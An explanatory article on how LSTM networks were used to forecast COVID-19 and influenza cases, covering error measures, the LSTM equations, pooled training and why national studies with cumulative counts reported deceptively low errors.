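# LSTM networks in epidemic forecasting: why they became the standard choice for whole countries and came late to smaller areas

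## How an LSTM turns past case counts into a forecast

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many people will test positive for a disease, enter hospital or die of it over the coming days or weeks. Hospitals and governments use the estimates to decide where to send nurses, ventilators and protective equipment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers tried deep learning. The review *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting* (2022) found 152 such studies from April 2020 to February 2022 and kept the 53 that passed its quality screening. In *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021) reported that the most popular model was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences. The LSTM studies mostly forecast whole countries, and they thought sparse data, irregular reporting and the work of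 preprocessing had probably kept researchers from smaller areas. Whether they were right depends partly on how the model works and how much data it needs.

### The task

The input is a time series, with one number per day or week for one place. The number may be new cases, which are those reported in that period, or cumulative cases, the running total, which can fall only if someone corrects the records. Subtracting yesterday's total from today's gives the new cases. The place may be a country or a sub-national area, such as a state, a city or one of the roughly 3,100 US counties.

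A forecasting model takes in a fixed number of past observations, called its input window, and predicts a value for a later date. The horizon is how far ahead that date is. Lucas and colleagues used a window of ten weeks and horizons of one to four weeks. In their work and in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public project that collects forecasts from many teams, a two-week horizon means the forecast is for cases in the second week from now, not the total for both weeks.

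The simplest forecast, called the persistence baseline, assumes that case counts will not change. If a county reported 200 cases this week, the baseline forecast is 200 for next week and 200 for the week after. This requires no training, so a trained model is useful only if its forecasts are more accurate.

### Measuring the error

Two measures dominate the LSTM literature. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average miss in cases, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average miss as a share of the true value. For $n$ forecasts $\hat{y}_j$ and true values $y_j$:

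$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}|\hat{y}_j - y_j| \qquad\qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{|\hat{y}_j - y_j|}{y_j}$$

MAE and MAPE can weight the same forecast errors very differently. Suppose one county reports 1,000 cases against a forecast of 900, and another reports 4 against a forecast of 8. The absolute errors are 100 and 4, so the MAE is 52, nearly all of it from the large county. The percentage errors are 10 and 100, so the MAPE is 55%, nearly all of it from the small one. MAPE can't be calculated for a week with no cases, because it divides by the reported count. Many small US counties had such weeks, so Lucas and colleagues reported MAPE only for the 50 most populous counties.

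Both measures judge a single number. Somebody planning hospital beds also needs to know how far off that number might be, so many forecasters publish ranges, such as an interval that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

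$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Width counts against the forecast, and so does every case by which the outcome falls outside. The weighted interval score combines $K$ such intervals with the median forecast $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

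For example, a forecast might have a median of 100 cases and one 80% interval from 70 to 140, so $\alpha$ is 0.2. If 120 cases occur, the interval score is the width, 70, and the weighted score is (10 + 7)/1.5, or about 11. If 160 occur, 20 above the interval, the interval score rises to 70 + 10 × 20 = 270, and the weighted score to (30 + 27)/1.5 = 38. Lower scores are better. The weighted score is measured in cases and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so it can be compared with an MAE.

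Bracher and colleagues warn that errors accumulate in forecasts of cumulative counts, so the longest horizons can dominate an average. They advise looking at each horizon separately. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, still calls the weighted interval score the field's de facto standard. It also reports coverage and a relative score. Coverage is the share of places whose interval contained the true value, which should be 80% for an 80% interval. The relative score ranks models by comparing them in pairs.

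### The older methods

Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, divide the methods into mechanistic models, which represent how a disease spreads, statistical models, which include neural networks, and hybrids of the two. The standard mechanistic model is compartmental. Its basic version, SIR, dates from the early twentieth century and moves a population of $N$ people between the states susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

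$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta I S}{N} \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta I S}{N} - \gamma I \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the speed of infection and $\gamma$ the speed of recovery. With $\beta$ = 0.3 and $\gamma$ = 0.1 per day, 100 infected people in a large population with almost no immunity cause about 30 infections in a day, while 10 of them recover. The ratio $\beta/\gamma$, here 3, is the reproduction number $R_0$, and an outbreak in such a population grows if $R_0$ exceeds 1. Modellers often add compartments, such as one for people who have been exposed but are not yet ill. The equations treat the people in a compartment as interchangeable, and Lucas and colleagues blame this assumption for weak forecasts, especially for small areas.

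Autoregressive models contain no theory of infection. They predict the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), the best known, usually starts by replacing the series with its changes from one step to the next. The textbook section *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* gives the full equation as

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q} + e_t$$

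where $y'$ is the differenced series and $e$ stands for the errors of the model at each step. A version with five past values and no past errors has six numbers to estimate, counting the constant. This is a real advantage. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, note that methods of this kind work well when data are scarce.

### Recurrent networks and the vanishing gradient

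A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs come close to known answers. An ordinary network could take five daily counts as five separate inputs, but nothing in its structure marks them as a sequence. A recurrent network takes them one at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, from each step to the next:

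$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b)$$

Here, $x_t$ is the latest count, $W$ and $V$ are tables of weights, $b$ is a list of constants called biases, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights are the same at every step, so a longer window does not make the network bigger.

Training compares the forecast with the true value, then works back through the time steps to calculate how much a small change in each weight would have changed the error. The result is the gradient, which determines which way to adjust the weights. Every step back multiplies the calculation by another factor. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) reduces this to a network with one unit, no input and no squeezing function, so that $x_t = w^t x_0$. After 50 steps, the effect of the starting value has shrunk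 to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, if $w$ is 0.9, and has grown 117-fold if $w$ is 1.1. The gradient shrinks or grows in the same way. If it vanishes, the network cannot learn from the distant past, and if it explodes, training becomes unstable.

With many units, the largest eigenvalue of $W$ takes the place of $w$. It is roughly the factor by which each multiplication by $W$ stretches the state in the long run. In a linear network, the gradient is guaranteed to vanish if this eigenvalue is below 1, while a value above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for the gradient to explode. With a sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds a quarter, the gradient is certain to vanish whenever the eigenvalue is below 4. To control explosions, Pascanu and colleagues scale the gradient down whenever it passes a threshold. This takes little computation, but it doesn't help when the gradient has already shrunk to almost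 zero.

### Inside the LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, gave the network a separate store, the cell state, through which the error could flow back without shrinking. They reported learning across gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Their version had no means of clearing the store. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that on a continuous stream of input the cell state could grow until the network broke down, and they added a forget gate. The equations in common use today, as Hewamalage and colleagues give them, are:

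$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{C}_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another list entry by entry, an operation written $\odot$. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state $C_{t-1}$ is kept. The candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ is new content, with values between −1 and 1, computed from the latest count and the previous hidden state. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added to the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state passes into the hidden state $h_t$. Each hidden state is used in the next step, and the last one in the window is used to compute the forecast.

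We can compute one update by hand for a single unit, using a scale on which 1 stands for 1,000 cases. Today's count is 500, so $x_t$ = 0.5. The previous hidden state is 0.2 and the previous cell state is 0.4. The weights are invented for this example; in a real network, training would set them.

| | Weight on $x_t$ | Weight on $h_{t-1}$ | Bias | Sum | After $\sigma$ or tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
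| Forget gate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| Input gate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Candidate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The new cell state is 0.79 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.60, or about 0.71. The new hidden state is 0.61 × tanh(0.71), or about 0.37. If this was the last day of the window, a final layer multiplies the hidden state by a weight to produce the forecast. With a weight of 1.5 and no bias, the result would be 0.56, or about 560 cases. To forecast a range as well as a single number, Lucas and colleagues gave their network one output for each quantile and changed the training target to match.

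The equation for $C_t$ addresses the vanishing gradient because, along the direct path from the old cell state to the new one, the old state is multiplied only by the forget gate and doesn't pass through a weight matrix or squashing function. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the limiting case, in which the forget gate is 1, the input gate is 0, and the cell state passes through every step unchanged. Even with the forget gate at 0.99, about 60% of the old state remains after 50 steps.

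How much the gates help depends on the task. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate was among the parts that mattered most. But Hewamalage and colleagues describe experiments on forecasting electricity load in which the plain recurrent network did about as well as the LSTM and trained faster. Many COVID-19 models had a window of only five days, and a signal multiplied by 0.9 at each step still has 59% of its strength after five steps. A plain recurrent network could have coped with such a short window, which makes almost no use of the LSTM's ability to remember over long sequences.

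### From one series to many examples

An LSTM trains on pairs of inputs and correct answers, which researchers get by sliding the window along the series. If the daily counts are 10, 12, 15, 20, 26, 31 and 40 and the window is five days, then 10, 12, 15, 20, 26 goes with the answer 31, and 12, 15, 20, 26, 31 goes with the answer 40. A series of $N$ observations and a window of $w$ give $N - w$ pairs. Neighbouring pairs share most of their numbers, so they hold less information than the same number of independent pairs.

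The counts usually need preprocessing. The sigmoid and tanh functions flatten out for large inputs, so a raw count of 50,000 would push every gate to its limit. When Hewamalage and colleagues left seasonal patterns in the data, they divided each series by its mean and then took logarithms, first adding 1 if the series contained zeros. Lucas and colleagues averaged the daily counts over seven days to smooth out the effects of weekends and holidays, and discarded every training example that contained a week with no new cases.

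A model that predicts one day ahead can forecast two weeks by the iterative (or recursive) method, which feeds each prediction back in as if it were an observation and runs the model again. With a five-day window, every input is itself a prediction from the sixth day of the forecast onwards. Errors compound as the steps repeat. If each step adds a 5% overestimate and the forecast scales with its inputs, it is 41% too high after seven days and nearly double the true figure after fourteen.

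Direct forecasting avoids the feedback by training models to predict the later dates themselves. The convenient way to do this with a neural network is to give the final layer one output per horizon, so that it produces all the values at once. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) uses "direct" only for a separate model at each horizon and calls the all-at-once version "multiple-output". Separate models make their forecasts independently, so they can produce a jagged curve where the true one is smooth. In the paper's comparison on 111 series from a forecasting competition, the multiple-output strategies did best. They leave slightly fewer training examples, because each example needs a complete set of answers. For instance, 150 days of data with a five-day input window give 139 examples when the output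 is seven days, instead of 145 when it is one day. *Stratify* (2024) describes compromises in which models predict a block of several steps, feed the block back in and predict the next, so that a four-week daily forecast could take four rounds instead of 28.

### More weights than data

An LSTM layer has a lot of weights. Let $d$ be the number of inputs at each step and $h$ the number of units (without a subscript, $h$ is a number and not the hidden state). Each of the three gates and the candidate needs $h \times d$ weights for the inputs, $h \times h$ for the previous hidden state and $h$ biases. The total is

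$$4h(d + h + 1)$$

One unit with one input has 12 weights, the 12 numbers in the table above. A layer of 50 units, a modest size, has 4 × 50 × 52 = 10,400 weights if the case count is its only input. Five months of one country's daily data contain about 150 observations, which yield 145 training examples with a five-day window. That is about 72 weights per example, whereas the autoregressive model with five past values had six coefficients in total.

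A network in this position can overfit, fitting random variation in the training data and then forecasting poorly for new dates. Researchers can reduce this risk by stopping training early or penalising large weights. But Hewamalage and colleagues list short individual series among the likely reasons why neural networks did badly in earlier forecasting competitions.

Their answer, since adopted by much of the forecasting field, is pooled training, in which one model with one set of weights is trained on the series of many areas. Forecasters call this a global model, and a model trained on a single series a local one. The hidden state still starts afresh for each area, and pooling alone does not make one county's cases an input to another county's forecast. The areas share the rule for turning past cases into a forecast. If 3,000 counties each provide 145 examples, the same 10,400 weights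 are trained on 435,000 examples, about 42 per weight. Separate models for those counties would need about 31 million weights in total.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, put the argument on a formal footing. They start from a standard result in learning theory. If a model selects one function from a set of $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible ones on the strength of $N$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error on new data stays below

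$$E_{out} < E_{in} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $E_{in}$ is its error on the training data. Separate models for $K$ areas have $K$ times as many examples in total, but they also select $K$ functions, so $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ grows $K$-fold too and little is gained. A pooled model selects only one function, and the allowance for overfitting shrinks by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{K}$, or about 55 for 3,000 counties. That figure is too generous for an epidemic. Counties in the same wave rise and fall together, so their examples are far from independent.

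The county model that Lucas and colleagues built depended on pooling data from all the counties. It takes ten inputs per week, including case counts, movement data and temperatures, and passes them through two LSTM layers of 64 units and two small final layers. By the formula above, with the final layers added, it has about 54,000 weights. The data began in April 2020 and the first test forecasts date from the end of October, by which time a single county had only about 20 training examples, too few to fit the network. All the counties together had roughly 60,000, before examples with empty weeks were removed.

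Places differ, so one rule may not suit them all. Hewamalage and colleagues expect pooling to work only for related series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman disagree. They prove that a single function can reproduce any set of forecasts that separate models could make, however different the series, provided that it uses each series from its beginning. The guarantee fails if the function uses only a limited window. For example, a pooled model that uses only the last five counts gives the same forecast for any two counties where those counts match, even if one is approaching its first peak and the other has just passed its third. A longer window helps, as do extra inputs that distinguish the counties. Another option is to pool only within groups of similar series, as *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) does.

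All of this applies to other models too. A pooled recurrent network won the M4 forecasting competition, but a pooled model built from decision trees won the next one, M5. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's tests, pooled linear models, which are little more than autoregression with shared coefficients, were competitive while using far fewer parameters than the simplest models fitted to each series separately. If a pooled LSTM beats an ARIMA model fitted to one county alone, pooling may be the reason, and the only way to tell is to compare the LSTM with a pooled linear model on the same data.

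## Why the LSTM was the model at hand when the pandemic began

When COVID-19 appeared, the LSTM was more than twenty years old and had proved successful in speech and handwriting recognition and in translation. That record made it an obvious choice for predicting other sequences. A few researchers had also tried it on influenza, with more mixed results.

### From speech recognition to forecasting

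Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 experiments used artificial data, and practical successes came later. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's own overview, lists many of them. In 2013 a stack of LSTMs set a record on TIMIT, a well-known speech benchmark, with only 17.7% of speech sounds wrong. Another LSTM helped its team win a US government evaluation of handwriting recognition. In 2014 a very large LSTM improved a system's English-to-French translations by reranking its candidate sentences.

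A long memory helps with language, where a word can depend on another many steps back, but it may not help with a series of numbers. *On the Suitability of Long Short-Term Memory Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, a post on the programming tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery, describes a 2001 test in which some of the LSTM's developers tried it on two standard series, one generated by an equation and one recorded from a laser. An ordinary network given the last few values all at once did better than an LSTM given them one at a time. The LSTM picked up the main rhythm of each series but couldn't follow the signal closely. The developers advised using it only where a fixed window of recent values was bound to fail.

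Forecasters got better results once they trained on many series together. DeepAR, which Amazon researchers published in 2017, is an LSTM trained on large collections of related series, such as the sales of thousands of products. At each step it outputs the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a single number. To forecast, it draws a random value from that distribution, feeds the value back in and repeats. Many such runs give a range of possible futures. The researchers reported errors around 15% lower than the best earlier methods.

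In the 2018 M4 competition, forecasters predicted 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and an LSTM-based network. For each series separately, the smoothing (a running average that favours recent values) estimated the level and the seasonal pattern, which Smyl divided out. The network, with weights shared across many series, forecast what remained. His error was nearly 10% below that of the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three smoothing methods. The six entries that used machine learning alone all did worse than the benchmark.

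By 2020 there was good evidence that recurrent networks could forecast if they had thousands of series to learn from, but neither DeepAR nor M4 was evidence that an LSTM could learn from one short series.

### Recurrent networks and influenza

Influenza was the natural first choice for forecasting because it returns every year and health agencies had recorded many seasons of it, usually as the share of clinic visits for influenza-like illness (a fever with symptoms such as a cough). In 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a forecasting challenge called FluSight, which Rodríguez and colleagues credit with helping a research community grow.

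Zhang and Nawata (2018), in *Multi-step prediction for influenza outbreak by an adjusted long short-term memory*, trained LSTMs on the first two-thirds of the national US rates from 2002 to 2017 and tested them on the rest. Each forecast used the current week, the 52 weeks before it and the 52 week-to-week changes. Using a separate LSTM for each horizon from two to thirteen weeks gave an average MAPE of 12.9%. A single LSTM that produced all the horizons at once did worse, at 18% or more, although that strategy had performed best in the comparison by Ben Taieb and colleagues.

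The iterative method was erratic. With three layers, its MAPE was 20% at two weeks and 427% at thirteen, but adding a fourth layer cut the thirteen-week figure to 14%. Because one extra layer can change its error thirtyfold, the method needs careful checking before anyone relies on it. The paper compares LSTMs only with one another, so it doesn't show how a simpler model would have scored at these horizons.

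Local forecasts came just as early. *Forecasting influenza-like illness dynamics for military populations* (Volkova, Ayton and colleagues, 2017) covered 31 military sites, most of them in the US. Its models used four weeks of clinic data, Twitter posts from within 25 miles of each site, or both. With clinic data alone, the LSTM did worse on most measures than a support vector machine, an older machine learning method. In one-week-ahead forecasts for six sites, the LSTM's root mean squared percentage error (which counts large misses more heavily than MAPE does) was 15.5%, compared with 10.4% for the support vector machine. The LSTM did much better when word counts from the tweets were the only input, with an error of 20% compared with 70%. In two-week-ahead forecasts for all 31 sites, adding tweets to the clinic data raised the LSTM's average correlation with the outcome from 0.53 to 0.74,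 but reduced its percentage error only from 62% to 58%.

Those networks were very large for the amount of data. Each LSTM layer had 2,048 units, or about 16.8 million weights even with a single input, while the 31-site forecasts had two years of weekly training data per site. Volkova and colleagues found that separate models for each site beat a joint one, although the argument for pooled training would suggest the opposite. The military was slow to adopt the method. Its Integrated Biosurveillance Branch has forecast influenza since 2019, but in *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, Cherukuri, Bova and colleagues (2025) evaluate the LSTM on the 2023–2024 season and still describe it as a method with potential.

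Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based recurrent neural network for influenza epidemic prediction*, made one-week-ahead forecasts for the Chinese city of Guangzhou. Trained on 370 weeks of data, a plain recurrent network had a MAPE of 13.2% and an LSTM 11.8%, so the gates cut the error by about a tenth. Their full model had a MAPE of 8.6%. It used a separate LSTM for each of the city's nine districts, another for the weather, and an attention layer that learned how to weight the districts. Local data therefore improved the forecast for the whole city. Zhu and colleagues believed they were the first to apply LSTMs to influenza outbreaks, although the military study had appeared two years earlier, which suggests how scattered this work was.

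### DEFSI and the missing county data

Researchers wanted county forecasts before 2020. Wang, Chen and Marathe (2019), in *DEFSI*, set out to produce them from state data because the CDC published influenza figures by state and region but not by county. Wang, Chen and Marathe (2020), in *TDEFSI*, extended the system and tested it on Virginia and New Jersey. Each state had 397 weekly observations, 251 of them for training, but there was no county history to train on.

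To solve this, they trained the LSTM on simulated epidemics. They used the real state data to estimate plausible ranges for the disease parameters. A simulator called EpiFast then ran 1,000 influenza seasons through a synthetic population in which individual people live, commute and infect one another. Every run produced 52 weeks of cases for the state and for each county. The network trained on 800 of these runs, or about 41,600 simulated weeks, and learned to predict next week's cases in every county from the state's past cases. To make a forecast, it needed only the real state data.

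The network had two branches, one for the preceding 52 weeks and one for the same time of year in the past five seasons. Training minimised the squared error plus two penalties:

$$\sum_t \left( \|\mathbf{z}_t - \hat{\mathbf{z}}_t\|^2 + \mu\left|\hat{y}_t - \sum_{c}\hat{y}^{\,c}_t\right| + \frac{\lambda}{K+1}\sum_{j}\max(-\hat{z}_{t,j},\,0) \right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ lists the cases in the state and its $K$ counties in week $t$, and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_t$ lists the forecasts. The first penalty applies when the county forecasts $\hat{y}^{\,c}_t$ don't add up to the state forecast $\hat{y}_t$, and the second when a forecast is negative. The constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set the weight of each penalty.

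At the state level, the system did best in New Jersey, but in Virginia SARIMA, which is ARIMA with a seasonal term, had the lowest MAPE. Wang and colleagues could check the county forecasts only in New Jersey, on 64 weeks of laboratory-confirmed cases per county, and there the system beat all five rivals. Four of them could not model counties. They forecast the state total and divided it among counties by population, so all their counties peaked in the same week. The fifth was EpiFast itself. The competition was weak, but the result shows that a network could learn something useful about counties from simulations.

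In *EpiDeep*, Adhikari, Xu and colleagues (2019) used short histories in another way, with a network that matched the current season so far to similar past seasons. They reported improvements of up to 40% over other methods.

### The reasons that authors gave

Researchers who used LSTMs to forecast influenza mostly justified the choice by the model's reputation. Volkova and colleagues pointed to its use in speech recognition, translation and image captioning. Zhu and colleagues mentioned the vanishing gradient and the success of deep learning in fields from computer vision to climate forecasting. Zhang and Nawata also cited the ability to learn long-term dependencies, but they had better evidence from an earlier study of the same US data, in which the LSTM had forecast one week ahead more accurately than five other methods, including ARIMA and random forests.

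For COVID-19, Lucas and colleagues chose an LSTM because they regarded such networks as the state of the art for finding patterns in temporal data. That view was more favorable than the 2001 test and the military results justified for plain numerical series.

Critics of compartmental models objected to the assumption that people mix uniformly. They also objected that relaxing it, by adding age groups, travel between places or a transmission rate that changes over time, leaves modellers with many parameters to calibrate. An LSTM needs no estimate of how long people stay infectious or how many contacts they have, which made it attractive for a new disease, especially to people with no training in epidemiology.

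Both reasons are weaker than they look. A national LSTM whose only input is the country's total has no information about where the cases are either, so its forecast is the same whether they are concentrated in one city or spread across the country. A model needs local inputs to benefit from dropping the assumption of uniform mixing. A compartmental model can also run on assumed parameters in the first week of an outbreak, when an LSTM has nothing to train on. The LSTM replaces a few uncertain parameters that have a medical meaning with thousands of weights that have none and must all be learned from the data.

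The data were the most convincing reason. Wang and colleagues describe US influenza surveillance as weekly and often one to four weeks late. For COVID-19, Johns Hopkins University ran a public repository of daily counts, with the national series in a single file. Lucas and colleagues saw this as a chance to re-examine the conventional methods. But the repository also had daily counts for US counties, so easy access better explains why people turned to data-driven models than why they forecast whole countries.

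### The part played by software

Convenience was probably one reason researchers chose the LSTM, though they seldom say so and it has to be inferred from their methods sections. Volkova and colleagues and Zhang and Nawata both used Keras, a free Python library in which adding an LSTM layer takes one line of code. Zhang and Nawata cite a tutorial on the Machine Learning Mastery site for their four ways of forecasting several weeks ahead. By 2020 a newcomer could copy a working LSTM forecaster from a web page and replace the example data with case counts. Lucas and colleagues note that dozens of teams from many academic fields and industries moved into COVID-19 forecasting from March 2020. Many of these teams probably knew such tools better than they knew epidemiology.

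In the comments on the Machine Learning Mastery post, its author, Jason Brownlee, warned a reader in 2018 that he had not seen any good results for a plain LSTM on time series, and that even linear models would beat it. He recommended ordinary networks with a fixed window for small problems. When somebody asked in April 2020 what counted as small, he suggested hundreds to thousands of observations. The daily Johns Hopkins series were then less than three months old, so each had fewer than 100 observations, below even that range.

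### Too few cases or too few days

Lucas and colleagues suggest that data-driven models were uncommon before COVID-19 because earlier outbreaks were too small. SARS infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2003, but only eight in the United States, too few for a neural network to learn to forecast American cases. With millions of COVID-19 infections, they argue, data was no longer scarce.

This is only half right, because sparsity can mean too few cases or too few time steps. A large number of infections makes each daily count less noisy, but it doesn't make the series longer. A country that had counted cases every day since late January 2020 had about 100 observations by the end of April, whether it had a thousand cases or a million. Rodríguez and colleagues describe an LSTM that Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues built early in the pandemic to forecast new cases from internet searches. Its performance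 fluctuated, and its developers blamed the small amount of training data. Lucas and colleagues avoided the problem by pooling data from thousands of counties, which isn't possible when training on a single national series.

COVID-19 also had no previous seasons. This undermines the influenza studies as precedents, since much of their accuracy may have come from seasonal patterns. Zhang and Nawata used 52 weeks of history because this had worked better than any shorter period in their earlier study. Wang and colleagues found the same in their simulations and attributed it to the yearly cycle. In the spring of 2020 there was no data from a previous year, and the first wave gave a network no example of a second. Even input windows longer than the usual few days therefore contained little history that an LSTM could use.

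### The alternatives

Several other methods were ready to use. ARIMA needed the least computation, and SARIMA's result in Virginia showed that it could compete with a far more elaborate system. Support vector machines had beaten the LSTM at the military sites. DeepCOVID, which Lucas and colleagues call the first published deep learning model for US COVID-19 data, used an ordinary feedforward network. It made state-level forecasts from cases, deaths and hospital admissions, with results close to those of the best compartmental models.

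These methods probably attracted fewer deep learning papers largely because they were not new, though this explanation is partly guesswork. ARIMA was decades old, and a paper that fitted it to one more series had little to offer a machine learning journal. The LSTM was new to most epidemiologists but already familiar to reviewers in computer science. LSTM papers often used ARIMA as a baseline.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was newer than the LSTM. Rodríguez and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which a transformer outperformed an LSTM on influenza, but it came out in January 2020, too late for many tutorials and worked examples to exist when the pandemic began. Hybrids of neural networks and disease models were rarer still. Wang and colleagues thought they were the first to train a deep network on a realistic, fine-grained simulation of an epidemic.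 Adapting their method to COVID-19 would have required a synthetic population, a simulator and some idea of how the new virus spread, whereas a national LSTM needed one column of numbers.

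## The national studies and what their accuracy figures meant

LSTMs are easy to build because they need only one column of numbers, and by 2021 researchers had applied them to most of the world's countries. Many studies reported errors below 2%. Much of that accuracy came from forecasting the running total of cases, as many of the studies did, because that total barely changes from one day to the next.

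### How common the LSTM was, and at what scale

The LSTM and its variants are the largest group in *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting*, both among all the studies found in the search and among those that passed screening. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Techniques Applied to COVID-19 Prediction*, reviewed 136 studies from 2020 to 2023 and found LSTMs in 64, more than any other deep learning model.

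Neither review counts studies by the size of the area they forecast, but the first lists the data behind 16 LSTM studies, which makes a rough count possible. Norlund, Jokar Arsanjani and Paasch (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal COVID-19 Modeling*, give their own count, which covers 363 studies that modelled both where and when cases occurred, whatever method they used.

| Area | LSTM studies listed in *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting* | Studies of all methods counted by Norlund and colleagues |
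|---|---|---|
| Several countries or the world | 7 | 11 |
| One country | 7 | 315 |
| State, province or region | 1 | 15 |
| City | 1 | 17 |
| Total | 16 | 358 |

Both columns probably overstate the national share. The first column lists Chandra, Jain and Chauhan's *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* (2021) under one country, but they also made forecasts for the states of Maharashtra and Delhi. Norlund and colleagues counted a study as national whenever its authors had not stated the scale, and their categories add up to 358 rather than 363. They also write that sub-national analyses were common, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 32 out of 358.

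Norlund and colleagues found that compartmental models dominated national work, while Bayesian models, which combine data with prior assumptions, were more common for regions and counties. They associate early deep learning with LSTM forecasts for US counties, which seems to reverse the usual picture, but they cite only one county study in support. They also excluded studies with no spatial component, which left out the most common kind of LSTM study, in which the model is trained on a single national series. Their figures do suggest that forecasters in general, not only those using LSTMs, preferred to study whole countries.

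Some researchers used LSTMs to forecast areas smaller than a country. Vadyala and colleagues forecast Louisiana with data from March to May 2020, and Pavlyutin and colleagues forecast Moscow. The Moscow model had two LSTM layers, of 144 and 48 units, and its error was fairly low two weeks ahead but much higher at 48 days. Cheng and colleagues include a study of London boroughs by Olsen and colleagues. Chandra and colleagues describe a study of Indian states by Bhimala and colleagues, in which weather data improved the LSTM's medium- and long-range forecasts.

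Some sub-national studies covered more people than some national ones. Maharashtra has about 123 million people and Delhi about 19 million, while New Zealand, the subject of one national study, has five million. A forecaster working on Maharashtra doesn't face the weeks of zero cases that make a rural county hard to forecast.

### Why an error below 1% was easy to reach

Suppose a country has had 1,000,000 cases and reports 5,000 new ones a day. The persistence baseline, applied to the total, predicts 1,000,000 again tomorrow. The true figure is 1,005,000, so the error is only about 0.5%, even though the forecast misses all 5,000 new cases.

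A slightly less crude rule adds yesterday's 5,000 new cases to the total. If 6,000 arrive instead, this forecast is 1,000 cases too low. Measured on new cases, the error is 17%. Measured on the total, it is 0.1%. Let $T$ be yesterday's total, $n$ the new cases that arrive and $\hat{n}$ the forecast of them. Then

$$\frac{|\hat{n} - n|}{T + n} = \frac{|\hat{n} - n|}{n} \times \frac{n}{T + n}$$

The first factor on the right is the percentage error on new cases. The second is that day's share of all cases so far, which is 0.6% in the example. This share tends to shrink as an epidemic goes on, so the MAPE can fall for months even if the forecasts don't improve.

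The same goes for R², the share of the variation in the data that the forecasts account for, which Cheng and colleagues found in 47 of their 136 studies. If a total grows by the same amount every day for $N$ days, the persistence baseline has

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{12}{N^2 - 1}$$

which is 0.987 over 30 days and 0.999 over 100 days. A value close to 1 is therefore no evidence of skill when the target is cumulative.

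*Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting* names a shortage of data and the practice of forecasting cumulative cases as the two main faults of the literature. It notes that persistence usually achieves a MAPE below 0.5% on cumulative cases, and recommends forecasting new cases instead.

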